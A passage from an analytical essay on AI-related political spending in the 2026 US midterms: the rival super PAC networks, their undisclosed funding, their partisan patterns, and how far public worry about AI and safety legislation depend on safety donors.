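This line-up complicates one of the criticisms from 2023. Raji feared that licensing would benefit both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman was urging Congress to adopt it. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Brockman, was funding efforts to prevent strict regulation while Anthropic funded efforts to promote it. Brockman's donations are personal, and the laws in dispute differ from the licensing proposed in 2023. Still, if safety rules simply protected the leading companies from competition, their leaders should have been on the same side.

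Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Leading the Future, which disliked Bores, helped to defeat him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

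After that both networks grew cautious. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million, which two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

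Spending also followed party lines more than the networks' two-party structure suggests. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. This pattern makes it easier for the administration to present AI safety as a left-wing cause.

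The totals leave out a lot of money. In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). White's site Citation Needed counts $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. The difference may include pledges and money held by Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. On the other side, Public First Action had received $30 million from undisclosed sources by June, according to an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The tracker also lists two Meta committees that together held $65 million in unspent money. Anthropic has given Public First money on the condition that it isn't used for elections, but such a gift can still free other money for campaigning.

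Skaggs's demand for disclosure would therefore affect both networks. People who object to hidden influence funded by effective altruists should also object to Build American AI, and vice versa. In September, the administration attacked only one side.

### Whether public concern depends on the donors

Many Americans now share the fear that the donors set out to spread. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Rouhandeh reports that more than 75 per cent had fears and concerns about the growth of AI in a CNN poll in September, and that seven in ten Americans oppose data centres near them. A respondent who calls the risk "moderate" may rarely think about it, so the Politico poll does not show that 63 per cent would vote on the issue.

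In November, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, Stan reports. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the building boom and disliked AI systems that "no one asked for". He mentioned lost jobs before the possibility that AI might "kill us all".

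Safety donors can have caused little of this anger, because their money has gone mainly to research, training and advocacy about advanced models. People don't need donor-funded training to oppose a data centre near their homes. The fear of extinction is harder to attribute. Donors helped bring it to politicians and the press, so they probably deserve some of the credit or blame for the 63 per cent, but in 2026 people also heard it from the heads of the largest AI companies. The administration's campaign doesn't seem to have helped, since Forlini reports that hostility to AI appears to have grown after it began.

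No poll described here asked worried people what worries them and where they first heard about it, which would test how much the donors still matter. If most named the hacks, their own jobs or something a chief executive said, they would probably stay worried even if every grant ended. The critics would have a stronger case if most named an open letter or a campaign group.

Legislation depends on the donors much more than public opinion does. Angry voters can make a politician want to act on AI, but they can't tell her how to test a model for dangerous abilities or what a company should have to report. In 2023, both supporters and critics of the Horizon fellows told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had too few technical experts of its own. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI work and Congress hired nobody to replace the people Coefficient pays for, lawmakers would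 get more of their advice from AI companies.
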